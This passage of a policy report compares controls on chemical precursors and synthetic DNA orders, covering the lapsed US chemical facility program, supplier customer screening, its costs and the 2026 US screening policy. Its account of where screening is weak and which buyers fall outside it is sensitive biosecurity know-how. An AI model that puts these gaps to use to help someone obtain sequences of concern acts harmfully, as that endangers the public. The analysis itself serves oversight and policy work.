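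Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, and inspectors were meant to visit every two years. Most of the standards covered things such as fences, access and computer security. One covered shipping and receipt, and in its guidance on that standard the department encouraged facilities to know their customers, so the program also had some influence on sales.

The program's legal authority expired in July 2023. According to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023), the House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage before the Senate's summer break. Congress had not restored the program when GAO reported three years later. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran it, can no longer require facilities to report their chemicals, admit inspectors or follow a security plan. CISA also told GAO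 that it can no longer collect the information it needs to identify high-risk sites.

The remaining measures are voluntary. CISA offers free advice, training and exercises through its ChemLock program, but it has cut most of the on-site assessments. Active staff supporting CISA's work on the chemical sector fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years.

CISA has not assessed the effects of the lapse, although it could have been a useful test of what the program achieved, since about 3,200 sites lost the same requirements on the same day. The old inspection data are also no longer in a form that GAO considered reliable. GAO's evidence on the consequences therefore comes mainly from interviews with CISA officials, the industry's coordinating council, three trade associations and six companies. All the companies had experience of the program, and GAO cautions that their views may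 not represent the whole industry. They agreed that the most serious loss was the vetting of staff and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot search themselves.

The vetting results are the only firm figures on this program's detection record. The department told GAO that it had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or about one in 38,000. The true rate may be lower, because GAO gives 500,000 as the number of people under continuous vetting when the program ended, which would exclude those who had already left. CISA spent about $500,000 a year on the vetting for roughly eight years, or around $300,000 per match, not including the facilities' own costs.

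Whether that is good value depends on what the 13 people intended, which their place on the watchlist does not establish. GAO treats the matches as evidence of a substantial risk. They show that people on the list sought or had access to high-risk sites, which is more than the select agent figures show. But the select agent checks covered far fewer people. The FBI's roughly 12,000 decisions up to 2004 found nobody with a terrorist link, which would probably have happened even at a rate of one in 38,000.

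GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer vetting to facilities that want it. The department refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems with collecting personal data under a voluntary scheme, and said that its existing support was sufficient. GAO stands by the recommendation. *Congress Must Act*, from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, calls for the whole program to be reinstated. Congress had renewed it four times. Companies rarely ask for inspections, but many had already paid for the security measures, and they could not get the watchlist checks elsewhere.

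### Whom the rules trust, and what that costs

The regimes treat buyers differently partly because the people they are meant to stop buy in different ways. Illegal drug producers need a steady supply in commercial amounts, so authorities have repeated chances to detect them through registers and export notices. Legitimate buyers of drug precursors also tend to be companies that order often and can spread the cost of a licence over many purchases. Someone planning a bombing may buy only once and may have no criminal record. A register of traders offers little protection against such a buyer, so European legislators tried to keep the strongest products from members of the public altogether.

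The explosives rules are less strict for professional users because farms and businesses need some of these chemicals to operate, and because a business leaves records that a seller can check. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on governments because it mainly targeted state weapons programs, and only governments could open their factories to inspectors.

| Regime | Who may obtain the most tightly controlled chemicals | Who checks | Who bears most of the burden |
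|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Users with one of four permitted purposes | Governments and OPCW inspectors | Chemical producers |
| EU explosives rules | Professional users, and licensed individuals in some countries | Sellers, plus the licensing authority | Private buyers and retailers |
| UK Poisons Act | Businesses and licensed individuals | Sellers and the Home Office | Private buyers and retailers |
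| EU drug-precursor rules | Licensed companies and institutions | National authorities and suppliers | Traders and laboratories |
| US facility security program, until 2023 | Buyers were not its main concern | Federal inspectors | Owners of high-risk sites |

Private buyers lose the most under the European explosives rules. In a country with a ban, a hobbyist with a harmless purpose cannot prove it and has to use a weaker product. Legislators judged the remaining private use above the upper limits "negligible" compared with the risk. That may be right for most households, but the rules still burden the few people who had such a use. Retailers have to know which of their products contain listed chemicals and train their sales staff, which is harder for a small shop than for a chain with a compliance department.

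The burden of drug-precursor law falls on companies and laboratories, and more heavily on small ones, because a licence fee costs the same whether its holder places two orders a year or two thousand. The European Parliament's committees accepted this point in November 2026, in a text that includes lower fees for smaller businesses and possible waivers or large reductions for some public-interest research bodies and laboratories.

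## How suppliers check customers and orders

Much of the law on precursors depends on a seller's judgement of a customer, and outsiders can best see how sellers make that judgement in the synthetic DNA trade. Companies in this trade make DNA and RNA to order from a sequence of letters that the customer sends. *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), reports that short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length pieces in about a week. The paper drew on workshops that EBRC held with suppliers, researchers and officials in 2024. Only a small share of customers work on dangerous organisms, usually to develop tests, treatments and vaccines.

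### From account to delivery

A new customer opens an account with a name, institution, address, phone number and email address. Software can check that the email address works, the delivery address belongs to the institution, and the customer's name is not on a sanctions list. Suppliers run further checks when an order comes in, such as comparing the payment details with the account. EBRC considers automation essential at this stage because staff cannot look at every order. Members of a laboratory often share one account, so the supplier verifies the account holder, who is responsible for knowing which colleague ordered what.

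The supplier also does sequence screening, which compares the ordered sequence with known sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. A sequence of concern is a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a pathogen's or toxin's ability to do harm. If the ordered sequence matches one, the software flags the order and a person has to review it.

The reviewer first works out whether the match matters. This can take detailed knowledge of the gene's function, because dangerous bacteria share many routine genes with harmless ones. In *Screening State of Play*, a study based on interviews with suppliers, Kane and Parker (2024) found that a large proportion of flags concerned import and export rules, and that many of the sequences were not necessarily dangerous.

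If the reviewer is still concerned, the supplier holds the order and asks the customer to explain what the DNA is for and provide supporting evidence. It then releases or refuses the order, keeps a record, and may report a refusal to the authorities. A good history with the supplier does not exempt a customer from these checks. None of the suppliers that Kane and Parker interviewed kept a list of customers who could buy any sequence of concern without review.

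### Five practices and four sets of guidance

Governments and industry now largely agree on what these checks should cover. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compared four documents from 2024: a US government framework, British government guidance, the main industry consortium's protocol, and an international standard. It found agreement on five practices, though each practice leaves questions open.

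| Practice | What the supplier does | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered screening | Makes basic checks on every order and closer ones on orders with a sequence of concern | Whether two levels are enough |
| Identity | Confirms who every customer is | Whether a working email address is enough for a harmless order |
| Legitimacy | Checks that a customer who orders a sequence of concern belongs to a genuine life-science institution | What a new company can offer as proof |
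| Legitimate use | Checks that the customer has a reason to need that particular sequence | How much detail to demand, and who is able to judge it |
| Supply chain | Finds out whether the customer is the end user and, if not, who will check the end user | How manufacturers and resellers should divide the work |

The documents differ more on how to carry out the checks. For sequences of concern, the British guidance and the consortium's protocol include government-issued identity documents in the checks, while the US framework and the international standard do not mention them. The British and US governments want suppliers to ask about the customer's biosafety officer, who oversees safe work with biological material at an institution. The consortium's protocol and the international standard do not explicitly call for this.

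Concern about the gene synthesis trade grew in 2006, when a Guardian reporter obtained a segment of smallpox DNA by mail order, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). In 2009, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed to screen both sequences and customers under a common protocol. In the IGSC's announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the companies put their combined share of world gene synthesis capacity at about 80 percent.

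Membership in the consortium is voluntary. At the time of Kane and Parker's interviews, the consortium tested a company's sequence screening when it joined but did not require another test. Under version 3.0 of the protocol, from 2024, members may supply a reseller only if it agrees to identify the end user and shows that it meets every requirement that would otherwise apply to that end user.

The international standard is ISO 20688-2, from the International Organization for Standardization. It deals mainly with the production and quality control of synthetic genes, which may be why it is less explicit about customers than the other documents are. For example, Carter and colleagues found that it covers supply-chain checks only partially or by implication. It does require suppliers to verify that a customer's information is consistent with the customer's activities.

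The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, wrote two forms that any supplier can use to apply these principles routinely. Every new customer fills in the New Customer Form, giving their identity and stating whether they are the end user. Only orders with a sequence of concern (SOC) need the SOC Order Form, which requires a description of the intended use, evidence of the customer's work, and a signature from whoever oversees biological risk for the project. Suppliers can use separate guidance to assess the answers.

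Writing one form for everyone proved hard. Some suppliers who saw early drafts worried that customers would take offence at having to prove their "legitimacy". IBBIS had planned to require a sign-off from every established institution, until reviewers pointed out that some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. Carter and colleagues include IBBIS staff, so they know these problems at first hand, but their paper does not measure whether the forms help suppliers make better decisions.

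### An invented order from a new company

The forms leave much to the reviewer's judgment. Suppose two scientists leave a university to develop a rapid test for a livestock disease. Their four-month-old company rents a bench in a shared laboratory building. They want a piece of DNA from the virus that causes the disease, to confirm that their test detects it.

A founder opens an account with a company email address. The company's website is a single page, and the delivery address is a shared building. A map shows laboratories there, but the supplier has to decide how much proof it needs that the company is a tenant. The founder's name also resembles one on a sanctions list. Such coincidences are common, especially with names originally written in other scripts, and a staff member clears the match after comparing the other details.

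The virus is on a control list, so the software flags the order, and a reviewer confirms that the gene counts as a sequence of concern. The founder has given the intended use as "research purposes", an answer that suppliers say they often get. The supplier puts the order on hold and asks for more detail.

The start-up's founder sends a one-page research plan, a certificate of incorporation, a letter awarding a small grant, and two papers from their university years. A university could probably have sent an approval from its biosafety committee. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023), either such an approval or registration to hold select agents can establish legitimacy by itself. The start-up's documents are all weaker evidence, which the guide recommends using in combination.

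For customers without a formal approval process, IBBIS recommends confirming that the institution meets at least two of four criteria: it is an established legal entity, provides biosafety oversight or training, has a life-science mission, or holds official approval for work with biological material. For a company incorporated four months ago, a certificate of incorporation helps show the first, though the reviewer has to decide whether four months counts as "established". A telephone call in which the building's safety manager confirms that tenants receive biosafety training would support the second.

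The supplier still has to judge whether the company needs this sequence. The two founders have published on a related virus, but not on this one. One reviewer might accept this as a natural change of direction for people starting a business, while another might ask for the full grant application. The company may also need a government permit, but Carter and colleagues note that it is not always clear how rules for whole pathogens apply to pieces of their DNA.

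In this case the supplier asks for the application, finds that it names the virus, and ships the order nine days after receiving it. The reviewer has established that the founders' documents are consistent, that they have the expertise to do the work they describe, and that the sequence suits that work. This is close to the test in the consortium's protocol, but it does not prove that the founders mean well. Another supplier could defensibly have shipped the order sooner or refused it.

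The health department's guide has seven worked examples, with customers ranging from a university professor to a hobbyist with no institutional affiliation. In six, the supplier ships the order, and in the seventh it holds the order until the customer provides enough information. The examples illustrate satisfactory answers well, but none shows the harder decision of refusing a customer who has answered the supplier's questions.

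### What suppliers said in 2023

Between September and November 2023, Kane and Parker asked 56 organisations how they checked customers and orders. These included DNA manufacturers, makers of benchtop synthesis machines and companies that sell screening services. Eighteen answered. Of the rest, 13 never replied, 15 declined, four declined but offered some information, and six stopped responding partway through.

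The respondents described broadly the same workflow, but their practices varied a great deal. Nine of the 13 established suppliers had built their own sequence screening, and others bought it from specialist firms. Seven evaluated their procedures regularly or at random. Some of the others believed that automation made this unnecessary, or that reviewing flagged orders would reveal any errors. Kane and Parker point out that such a review can catch only false positives (legitimate orders that the system flagged), not orders that the system should have flagged but missed.

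The greatest concern was reporting. Seven respondents knew they could report concerns to the FBI, but only four of them were certain that company procedure called for it. Many defended the lack of a procedure by saying they had never needed one. Those that had reported an order had done so only once or twice.

These answers probably overstate how rigorous the industry's checks were. Fourteen of the 18 respondents were consortium members and another was the consortium itself, and a company with poor checks had good reason to decline an interview. Kane and Parker think that practice across the trade was likely less rigorous, perhaps much less. With so few respondents, the exact counts matter less than the finding that even companies willing to discuss their security often had no plan for reporting a suspicious order.

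Suppliers have received much more guidance since then. HHS (2023) issued new recommendations while the interviews were under way, with baseline standards for suppliers and best practices for their customers. According to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* (Sharkey, Lekveishvili and colleagues, 2024), one change encourages customers to declare a sequence of concern and send evidence of their legitimacy when they place the order. Suppliers had traditionally asked for evidence only after flagging an order. The four documents that Carter and colleagues compared came out the following year.

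The checks are also becoming less voluntary. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces this shift through executive action and proposed laws. A US policy of 5 November 2026 requires federally funded researchers to buy from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report. The title of NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* suggests that the policy does not cover other buyers.

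Reporting seems to have changed less, at least up to 2024. Participants in that year's EBRC workshops said suppliers still relied on intuition when deciding whether to contact the FBI, and that their practices differed widely. The participants disagreed about what to do when a customer stops replying. Some saw this as a warning sign, and others thought the customer might have missed an email or lost interest.

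### Microbial strains and chemicals

Culture collections, which keep and sell microbial strains, already know what each item in their catalogue is and how dangerous it is. They do not need to screen sequences, so their checks concentrate on the recipient. A collection typically supplies institutions, asks for evidence of a suitable laboratory before sending a more dangerous strain, and has the recipient sign a material transfer agreement, a contract that limits what the recipient may do with the material. In the United States, a government official must also authorise transfers of select agents.

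Some suppliers of ready-made DNA use the same kind of contract. Two told Kane and Parker that their agreements either prohibit resale or require the next recipient to go through the same customer screening. One thought the contract reduced the need for its own monitoring. That may be optimistic, since a customer can sign a contract without intending to honour it. These agreements also take time to write, which makes them impractical for a company that promises delivery in days.

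Many chemicals have so many ordinary uses that distributors can learn little about a buyer from the product alone. They have to check whether the product and amount make sense for the customer's business. Under the EU rules on explosives precursors, one check of a regular professional customer can remain valid for a year. A DNA supplier cannot rely on an earlier check of sequences in this way, because each order may contain one the customer has never bought before.

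In all three trades, a supplier can check an institution more easily than a person, and a familiar customer more easily than a new one. Chemical distributors and DNA suppliers also sell through resellers, who may be the only people to have met the end user. Carter and colleagues consider screening through resellers the least developed part of customer screening for DNA. Screening that suits a national reseller, which may handle many orders and know little about its customers, does not suit a university facility that assembles DNA for its own researchers, handles few orders and knows its customers well.

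### What the checks cost

Published estimates of the cost of screening an order range from pennies to several hours of expert time, mainly because they measure different parts of the process. Suppliers told the US health department that following its 2010 guidance cost about $15 an order, according to Sharkey and colleagues. That cost had stayed flat while DNA became cheaper, so screening took up a growing share of the price. Many suppliers said manually reviewing false positives cost the most because it requires expert staff.

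*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) reports that suppliers flag about 5 percent of synthetic DNA orders and that a single flag can take several hours to review. At that rate, a company with 1,000 orders a month would have 50 to review. If each took three hours, the work would occupy roughly one full-time employee. That salary would be a much greater burden on a firm with fewer than ten staff than on a large manufacturer.

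Checking the customer costs far more than checking the sequence. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates for flagged orders of £73 to check the customer and 53 pence to check the sequence. In the paper's own trial, two specialists took an average of 15.6 minutes per customer, at a cost of about $14. These figures cover only a search of public records and an initial decision, not any further correspondence with the customer.

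EBRC notes that more thorough checks reduce the profit on each order and may irritate customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Suppliers therefore have a financial reason to ask as little as possible. Seven of the suppliers that Kane and Parker interviewed charged customers for at least part of the cost of screening or of handling import and export rules. Most consortium members in the study noticed the expense, but many considered it reasonable compared with the consequences of making something dangerous.

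The main drawback for customers is delay. A review that takes several days can double the wait for a gene that normally arrives in a week, and customers with the least paperwork wait longest. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that, in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, even scientists at well-known universities commonly order from private email accounts. An email check designed around American or European universities would treat these scientists as doubtful. Biosafety committee review is not standard in every country, and some countries have no national licence for researchers to show.

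Small companies have a similar problem. A start-up may have no publications and may keep its plans off the internet to protect an invention. Acelas and colleagues warn that customers with a limited online presence face longer reviews or closer scrutiny, and that this could affect researchers in low- and middle-income countries most, since they already have trouble getting access to biotechnology. The concern is plausible and comes from people who know the process well, but neither they nor Carter and colleagues count the legitimate customers who gave up or were refused, so the size of the problem is unknown.

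### Proposals for lighter checks

Most of the proposed remedies would move work away from the supplier's reviewers. The simplest is to automate identity checks. Banks already use commercial services that compare a person with an official document, and Carter and colleagues suggest that DNA suppliers do the same. Another option is to attach a verified identity to ORCID, a system of personal identification numbers that many researchers already use. This would help customers from little-known institutions because it does not depend on the institution, but it would not establish why a customer wants a particular sequence.

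Software can also gather evidence about a customer's work. Acelas and colleagues had five AI models and two human specialists check the same 41 customer profiles, which were based on real researchers. The best model decided correctly whether to raise a concern in 90.2 percent of checks, compared with 89.0 percent for the specialists, a difference too small to be meaningful. Using the model cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18, which includes the time of a person who reviewed its report and decided what to do with the order.

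The comparison was somewhat uneven. The specialists were co-authors who had received no training for the task, while the research team had refined the models' instructions over several rounds. The lead author graded the decisions knowing which came from specialists and which from models. However, all the models predated November 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

A bigger limitation is that every profile belonged to someone whose record could be found. The savings are therefore most certain for established researchers, who were already the easiest to check. If suppliers adopt such tools, a professor may get an answer in minutes while a new company still waits for a person to read its documents. That would widen the gap in waiting times unless suppliers spend some of the time they save on the harder cases.

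Another proposal is to reuse existing approvals. A biosafety committee, licensing authority or research funder may have examined a project in more depth than any supplier could. SecureDNA, which runs a sequence-screening system, is piloting certificates that link a biosafety officer's approval to particular sequences, so that the screening software can take the approval into account. The customer could then order from several suppliers after one review.

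Participants in the EBRC workshops disagreed about this kind of advance approval. It would spare regular customers from answering the same questions repeatedly, but suppliers would have to trust whoever issued the certificates. Some participants feared that approved customers would become targets for fraud, or that the system would favour well-funded research groups. They preferred to treat every order as unproven. Biosafety officers might lack the time for this work or the expertise to judge every sequence.

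Rose and colleagues suggest requiring a second person, ideally the biosafety officer, to approve each flagged order in case someone is misusing a legitimate account, although this would make the process slower. The requirement is easy enough to meet at a university, but at a two-person company the second approver might be the other founder, so they say someone would first need to set criteria for who qualifies. They also propose public money to offset the cost of screening, with more help for smaller suppliers.

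*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the funder Sentinel Bio, lists four goals for 2030. One is for legitimate customers to have easy and inexpensive access, and another is for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers. These two goals will conflict if wider screening simply means more forms.

Carter and colleagues propose a minimum standard that specifies what a supplier must establish and accepts different evidence in different places. A laboratory in a country with national licences would show its licence, and one elsewhere could show a grant or an established collaboration. They would also add worked examples from a wider range of countries and businesses, and require more evidence for riskier sequences. This would help a company like the invented start-up more than advance approval would, because the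 company has no committee to approve it but does have a grant, a lease and a safety manager the supplier can phone.

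## Rules for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA

For most of the trade's history, DNA suppliers checked customers and orders voluntarily. Legislators wrote the laws on dangerous pathogens to cover whole organisms, and they fit made-to-order genetic material poorly.

### From organisms to sequences

The select agent rules mostly apply to physical materials that a laboratory can store and label, whereas a DNA supplier receives an order as a sequence of letters. Related organisms share much of their DNA, so one sequence can match both a listed virus and a harmless one, and a fragment of a dangerous genome may do nothing by itself. Controls on transfers are also based on the assumption that anyone who wants an agent must get a sample from someone who has it. In 2002, researchers in New York undermined that assumption when they reported making poliovirus from synthetic genetic material.

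Two years later, Congress made it a serious crime to acquire or synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, and ran into the problem of how to define the virus. The law defined it by its genetic similarity to known smallpox strains. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, explain that this definition arguably also covered the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. DNA suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a felony.

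In December 2006, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed how the existing rules applied to synthetic DNA. The select agent list already included viral genomes and toxin genes, but the board found that scientists did not agree on which other sequences belonged with a listed agent, or on how to screen orders for them. It recommended common screening standards and a requirement that federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that met them. It also asked for a study of rules based on what a sequence does rather than which organism it comes from.

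A rule based on function can cover a harmful gene even if it comes from an unlisted organism. But biologists do not know what every gene does, so whether the rule covers a particular gene may depend on an expert's judgement. Suppliers had much the same argument in 2009. One group of firms wanted human experts to examine the closest match to each order. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed an automatic comparison with a prepared list, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Epstein and colleagues report that critics considered the proposal weaker than the screening many firms already did, and its backers had withdrawn it by September.

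### From voluntary guidance to a funding condition

A federal working group that met from 2007 first chose voluntary guidance, because officials could update it as the science changed and would not have to create a new regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the guidance in 2010 and finished revising it in 2023. According to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the HHS office for emergency preparedness, the revision extends to customers and resellers as well as manufacturers, and recommends that they all verify who receives a sequence of concern and keep records of each transfer. It also advises makers of benchtop synthesizers, the machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

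The first national requirement came from AI policy. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that also covered synthetic biology, and in April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) responded with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The framework made screening a condition of federal research money, as the advisory board had suggested in 2006. Institutions that took the money would have to buy from suppliers that met baseline standards, though the government relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they did.

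*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two planned stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers were to screen for sequences from listed agents and verify the customers whose orders matched. From October 2026, they were also to screen for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whether or not they came from a listed organism. The second stage would have introduced part of the function-based approach.

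Neither stage went to plan. The Trump administration withdrew Biden's AI order in January 2025, which put the framework's standing in doubt. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. The order required OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and strengthen enforcement. It also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding. OSTP had issued nothing when the deadline passed on 3 August 2025. According to Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, nobody could say which standards applied. In June 2026, Epstein and colleagues still described the path ahead as uncertain.

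The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (document number NSTM-6), on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

### What the 2026 policy requires

The policy binds recipients of federal life sciences funding and any subrecipients of that money. Once it is fully in force, they must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers from a certified "Adherent Supplier". According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains research staff, HHS will keep a public list of these suppliers in coordination with the Agriculture Department.

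To qualify, a supplier has four main duties:

- It sends every order above a minimum length to a screener, the software or service that does the sequence screening, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) must have verified.
- It checks who the customer is.
- It reports concerns that it cannot resolve to federal authorities.
- It keeps screening records and its exchanges with customers for at least eight years.

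A manufacturer and a reseller can meet these duties jointly, which helps when only the reseller has met the customer.

The largest change from the 2024 framework is that NIST will judge the screening. It will write the standards, test screeners against them, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, NIST will also red-team screeners and suppliers, testing them as an adversary might. Under the 2024 framework, two suppliers could both claim to comply while using different databases and flagging different sequences. A shared list and a common test should narrow those differences. They also make the system depend on NIST's choices, so a sequence it leaves off the list could pass every supplier's screening.

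The 2024 framework asked suppliers to report suspicious orders, but many had no settled procedure for doing so. Under the new policy, verified screeners also send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and NIST will set common procedures and timelines. Because most flagged orders come from legitimate customers, how useful these reports are will depend heavily on how much detail NIST asks for and how quickly it must be sent.

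The eight-year minimum for keeping records is longer than the 18 months that applies to European sellers of explosives precursors. A long period suits DNA orders because an investigator may not know which sequence matters until well after the sale. But it also means suppliers hold years of data on unpublished research, which customers may want to keep from competitors.

*Benchtop synthesizers.* A laboratory that prints its own DNA does not place an order that a supplier could check. The 2024 framework covered the sale of the machines, which let a manufacturer vet the buyer once. The new policy also covers each use. The machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, and NIST must verify the conditions for any limited offline use. These rules apply to new machines. According to 王, the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs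 for machines already in laboratories.

Compliance with these rules is material to federal payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A violation can lead to an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control purchasing centrally. A supplier that doesn't comply loses access to federally funded customers.

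The policy immediately replaced the 2024 framework and will supersede the relevant parts of the 2023 HHS guidance once it is fully in place. Its duties phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027. The purchasing deadlines had not yet arrived when CITI Program published its guide on 30 November 2026, so there is no evidence so far on how the policy works in practice.

NIST may be unable to keep to this timetable, because its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". 王 quotes Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, who said that the agency had a lot to do in a short time without assured money. Endy still called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. NIST has a head start because in February 2024 it began working with a non-profit research consortium on safety tools for synthetic biology. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*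 describes the continuing program.

Universities will do much of the remaining work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who welcomed the policy, told the same reporters that it would greatly increase the workload of institutions' biosafety officers. In 2025, before this policy existed, Gillum and Moritz warned in *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* that the shift from controlling organisms to controlling sequences could overburden institutions with few resources. They feared oversight that looked thorough on paper but added little protection. NIST's tests of screeners address part of that concern because they measure performance rather than paperwork, but they don't reduce the workload at a small college with one part-time safety officer.

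### Buyers without federal money

The main objection to the policy is that it binds only buyers who take federal research money. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. According to the text, officials should carry out the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI points out that there is no mechanism for doing this.

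The share of the market outside this policy is hard to estimate. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25 percent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The share of DNA orders outside the policy could well be larger than that share of research, because drug companies are among the biggest buyers of synthetic DNA.

Counting orders may also be a poor way to judge the policy, because a person planning an attack is unlikely to hold a federal grant. The policy affects someone outside the research system mainly if suppliers treat all customers the way they must treat federally funded ones.

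Many companies that already send university orders to a verified screener will probably screen their other orders too, because they would have to maintain a second process to exempt them. Esvelt hopes that the policy will push firms to screen all their customers for this reason. This is least likely at suppliers with only private customers, which have little reason to take on the cost of screening. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* warns that the cost can discourage even firms that believe in screening, and the policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards.

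A future administration could also revise or withdraw the policy, as happened to the executive order behind the previous one. Two bills in Congress would create a statute, which would be harder to undo.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on 29 January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector, and say it includes a concrete means of enforcement. H.R. 10197, on the security of nucleic acid synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce, followed in the House on 31 August. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists the House bill as bipartisan and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce.

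Neither bill had become law by 12 November 2026, when NTI urged the sponsors to merge them. NTI wants the merged bill to cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers that sells to US or foreign customers, whoever funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year of enactment and review them every two years. NIST would test the screeners, including on sequences designed with AI. NTI wants the bill passed early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills not passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce their proposal.

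Several large US manufacturers support a screening rule for the whole market, which makes sense for firms that already pay for screening. Mehta and Hopkins warn that a badly drafted law could protect these companies from new competitors. They suggest encouraging independent screening services and publishing clear NIST standards, so that small suppliers can buy screening instead of building their own. They caution that a mandate could shrink the market if it arrives before there are enough of these services. They also warn that without reliable ways to measure what a screening tool catches, mandates could become "compliance exercises without substantive security value".

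Members of Congress introduced bills on gene synthesis in 2023, but none became law, which gives reason to doubt that future bills will pass. Mehta and Hopkins, who are generally hopeful, concede that disputes over committee jurisdiction can block even bipartisan bills. Among the states, California passed a law on gene synthesis purchases at its public universities in 2022, and legislators there and in New York have since proposed wider requirements.

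### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

Other governments have the same choice between advice, conditions on public money and a general duty, and they have made it differently.

| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (NSTM-6) | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and through them their suppliers | Loss of funding; False Claims Act | In force by stages until October 2027 |
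| United Kingdom | Suppliers and users, as advice | None comparable to the US funding condition | Guidance published in October 2024 |
| European Union | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | National audits; fines of up to 5 percent of annual global revenue | Proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Private suppliers, under rules that regulators would write | Left largely to regulators | Bill under consideration, but stalled |

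*UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), calls for much the same checks as the American guidance of 2023, with closer scrutiny of riskier orders. British suppliers are not required to follow it, and the position in the United States was roughly the same before 2024.

The European Commission has proposed the broadest duty of the four, as part of a wider law on biotechnology. It would apply regardless of who funds the buyer, which addresses the main objection to the American policy. Member states would enforce it by auditing suppliers according to risk. The 27 governments could audit differently, just as national practice varied under the first European rules on explosives precursors.

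New Zealand's screening proposal is part of its Gene Technology Bill, which would also change the rules on genetically modified organisms. Those other changes are controversial and have delayed the whole bill. The European proposal is also part of a larger bill and could be delayed in the same way. However, a larger bill can help screening become law when a legislature would not have found time for it alone.

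US rules may have more effect abroad than any of these. US buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of world purchases of synthetic DNA, according to Mehta and Hopkins, and foreign suppliers must meet US terms to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. That estimate assumes rules for the entire US market, but the present policy covers only part of it. China has no national screening policy, although some of its largest manufacturers belong to the industry's voluntary consortium.

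Much of the world has no rules for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Zakaria and colleagues think that governments in many low- and middle-income countries have not yet taken up the subject, and they see little sign of active opposition. If so, a cheap screening service and a model rule might achieve more there than diplomatic pressure.

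### Why AI has raised the priority

OSTP presented its 2024 framework as a way to manage the risks of AI, and those risks have since become the most common argument for making screening compulsory.

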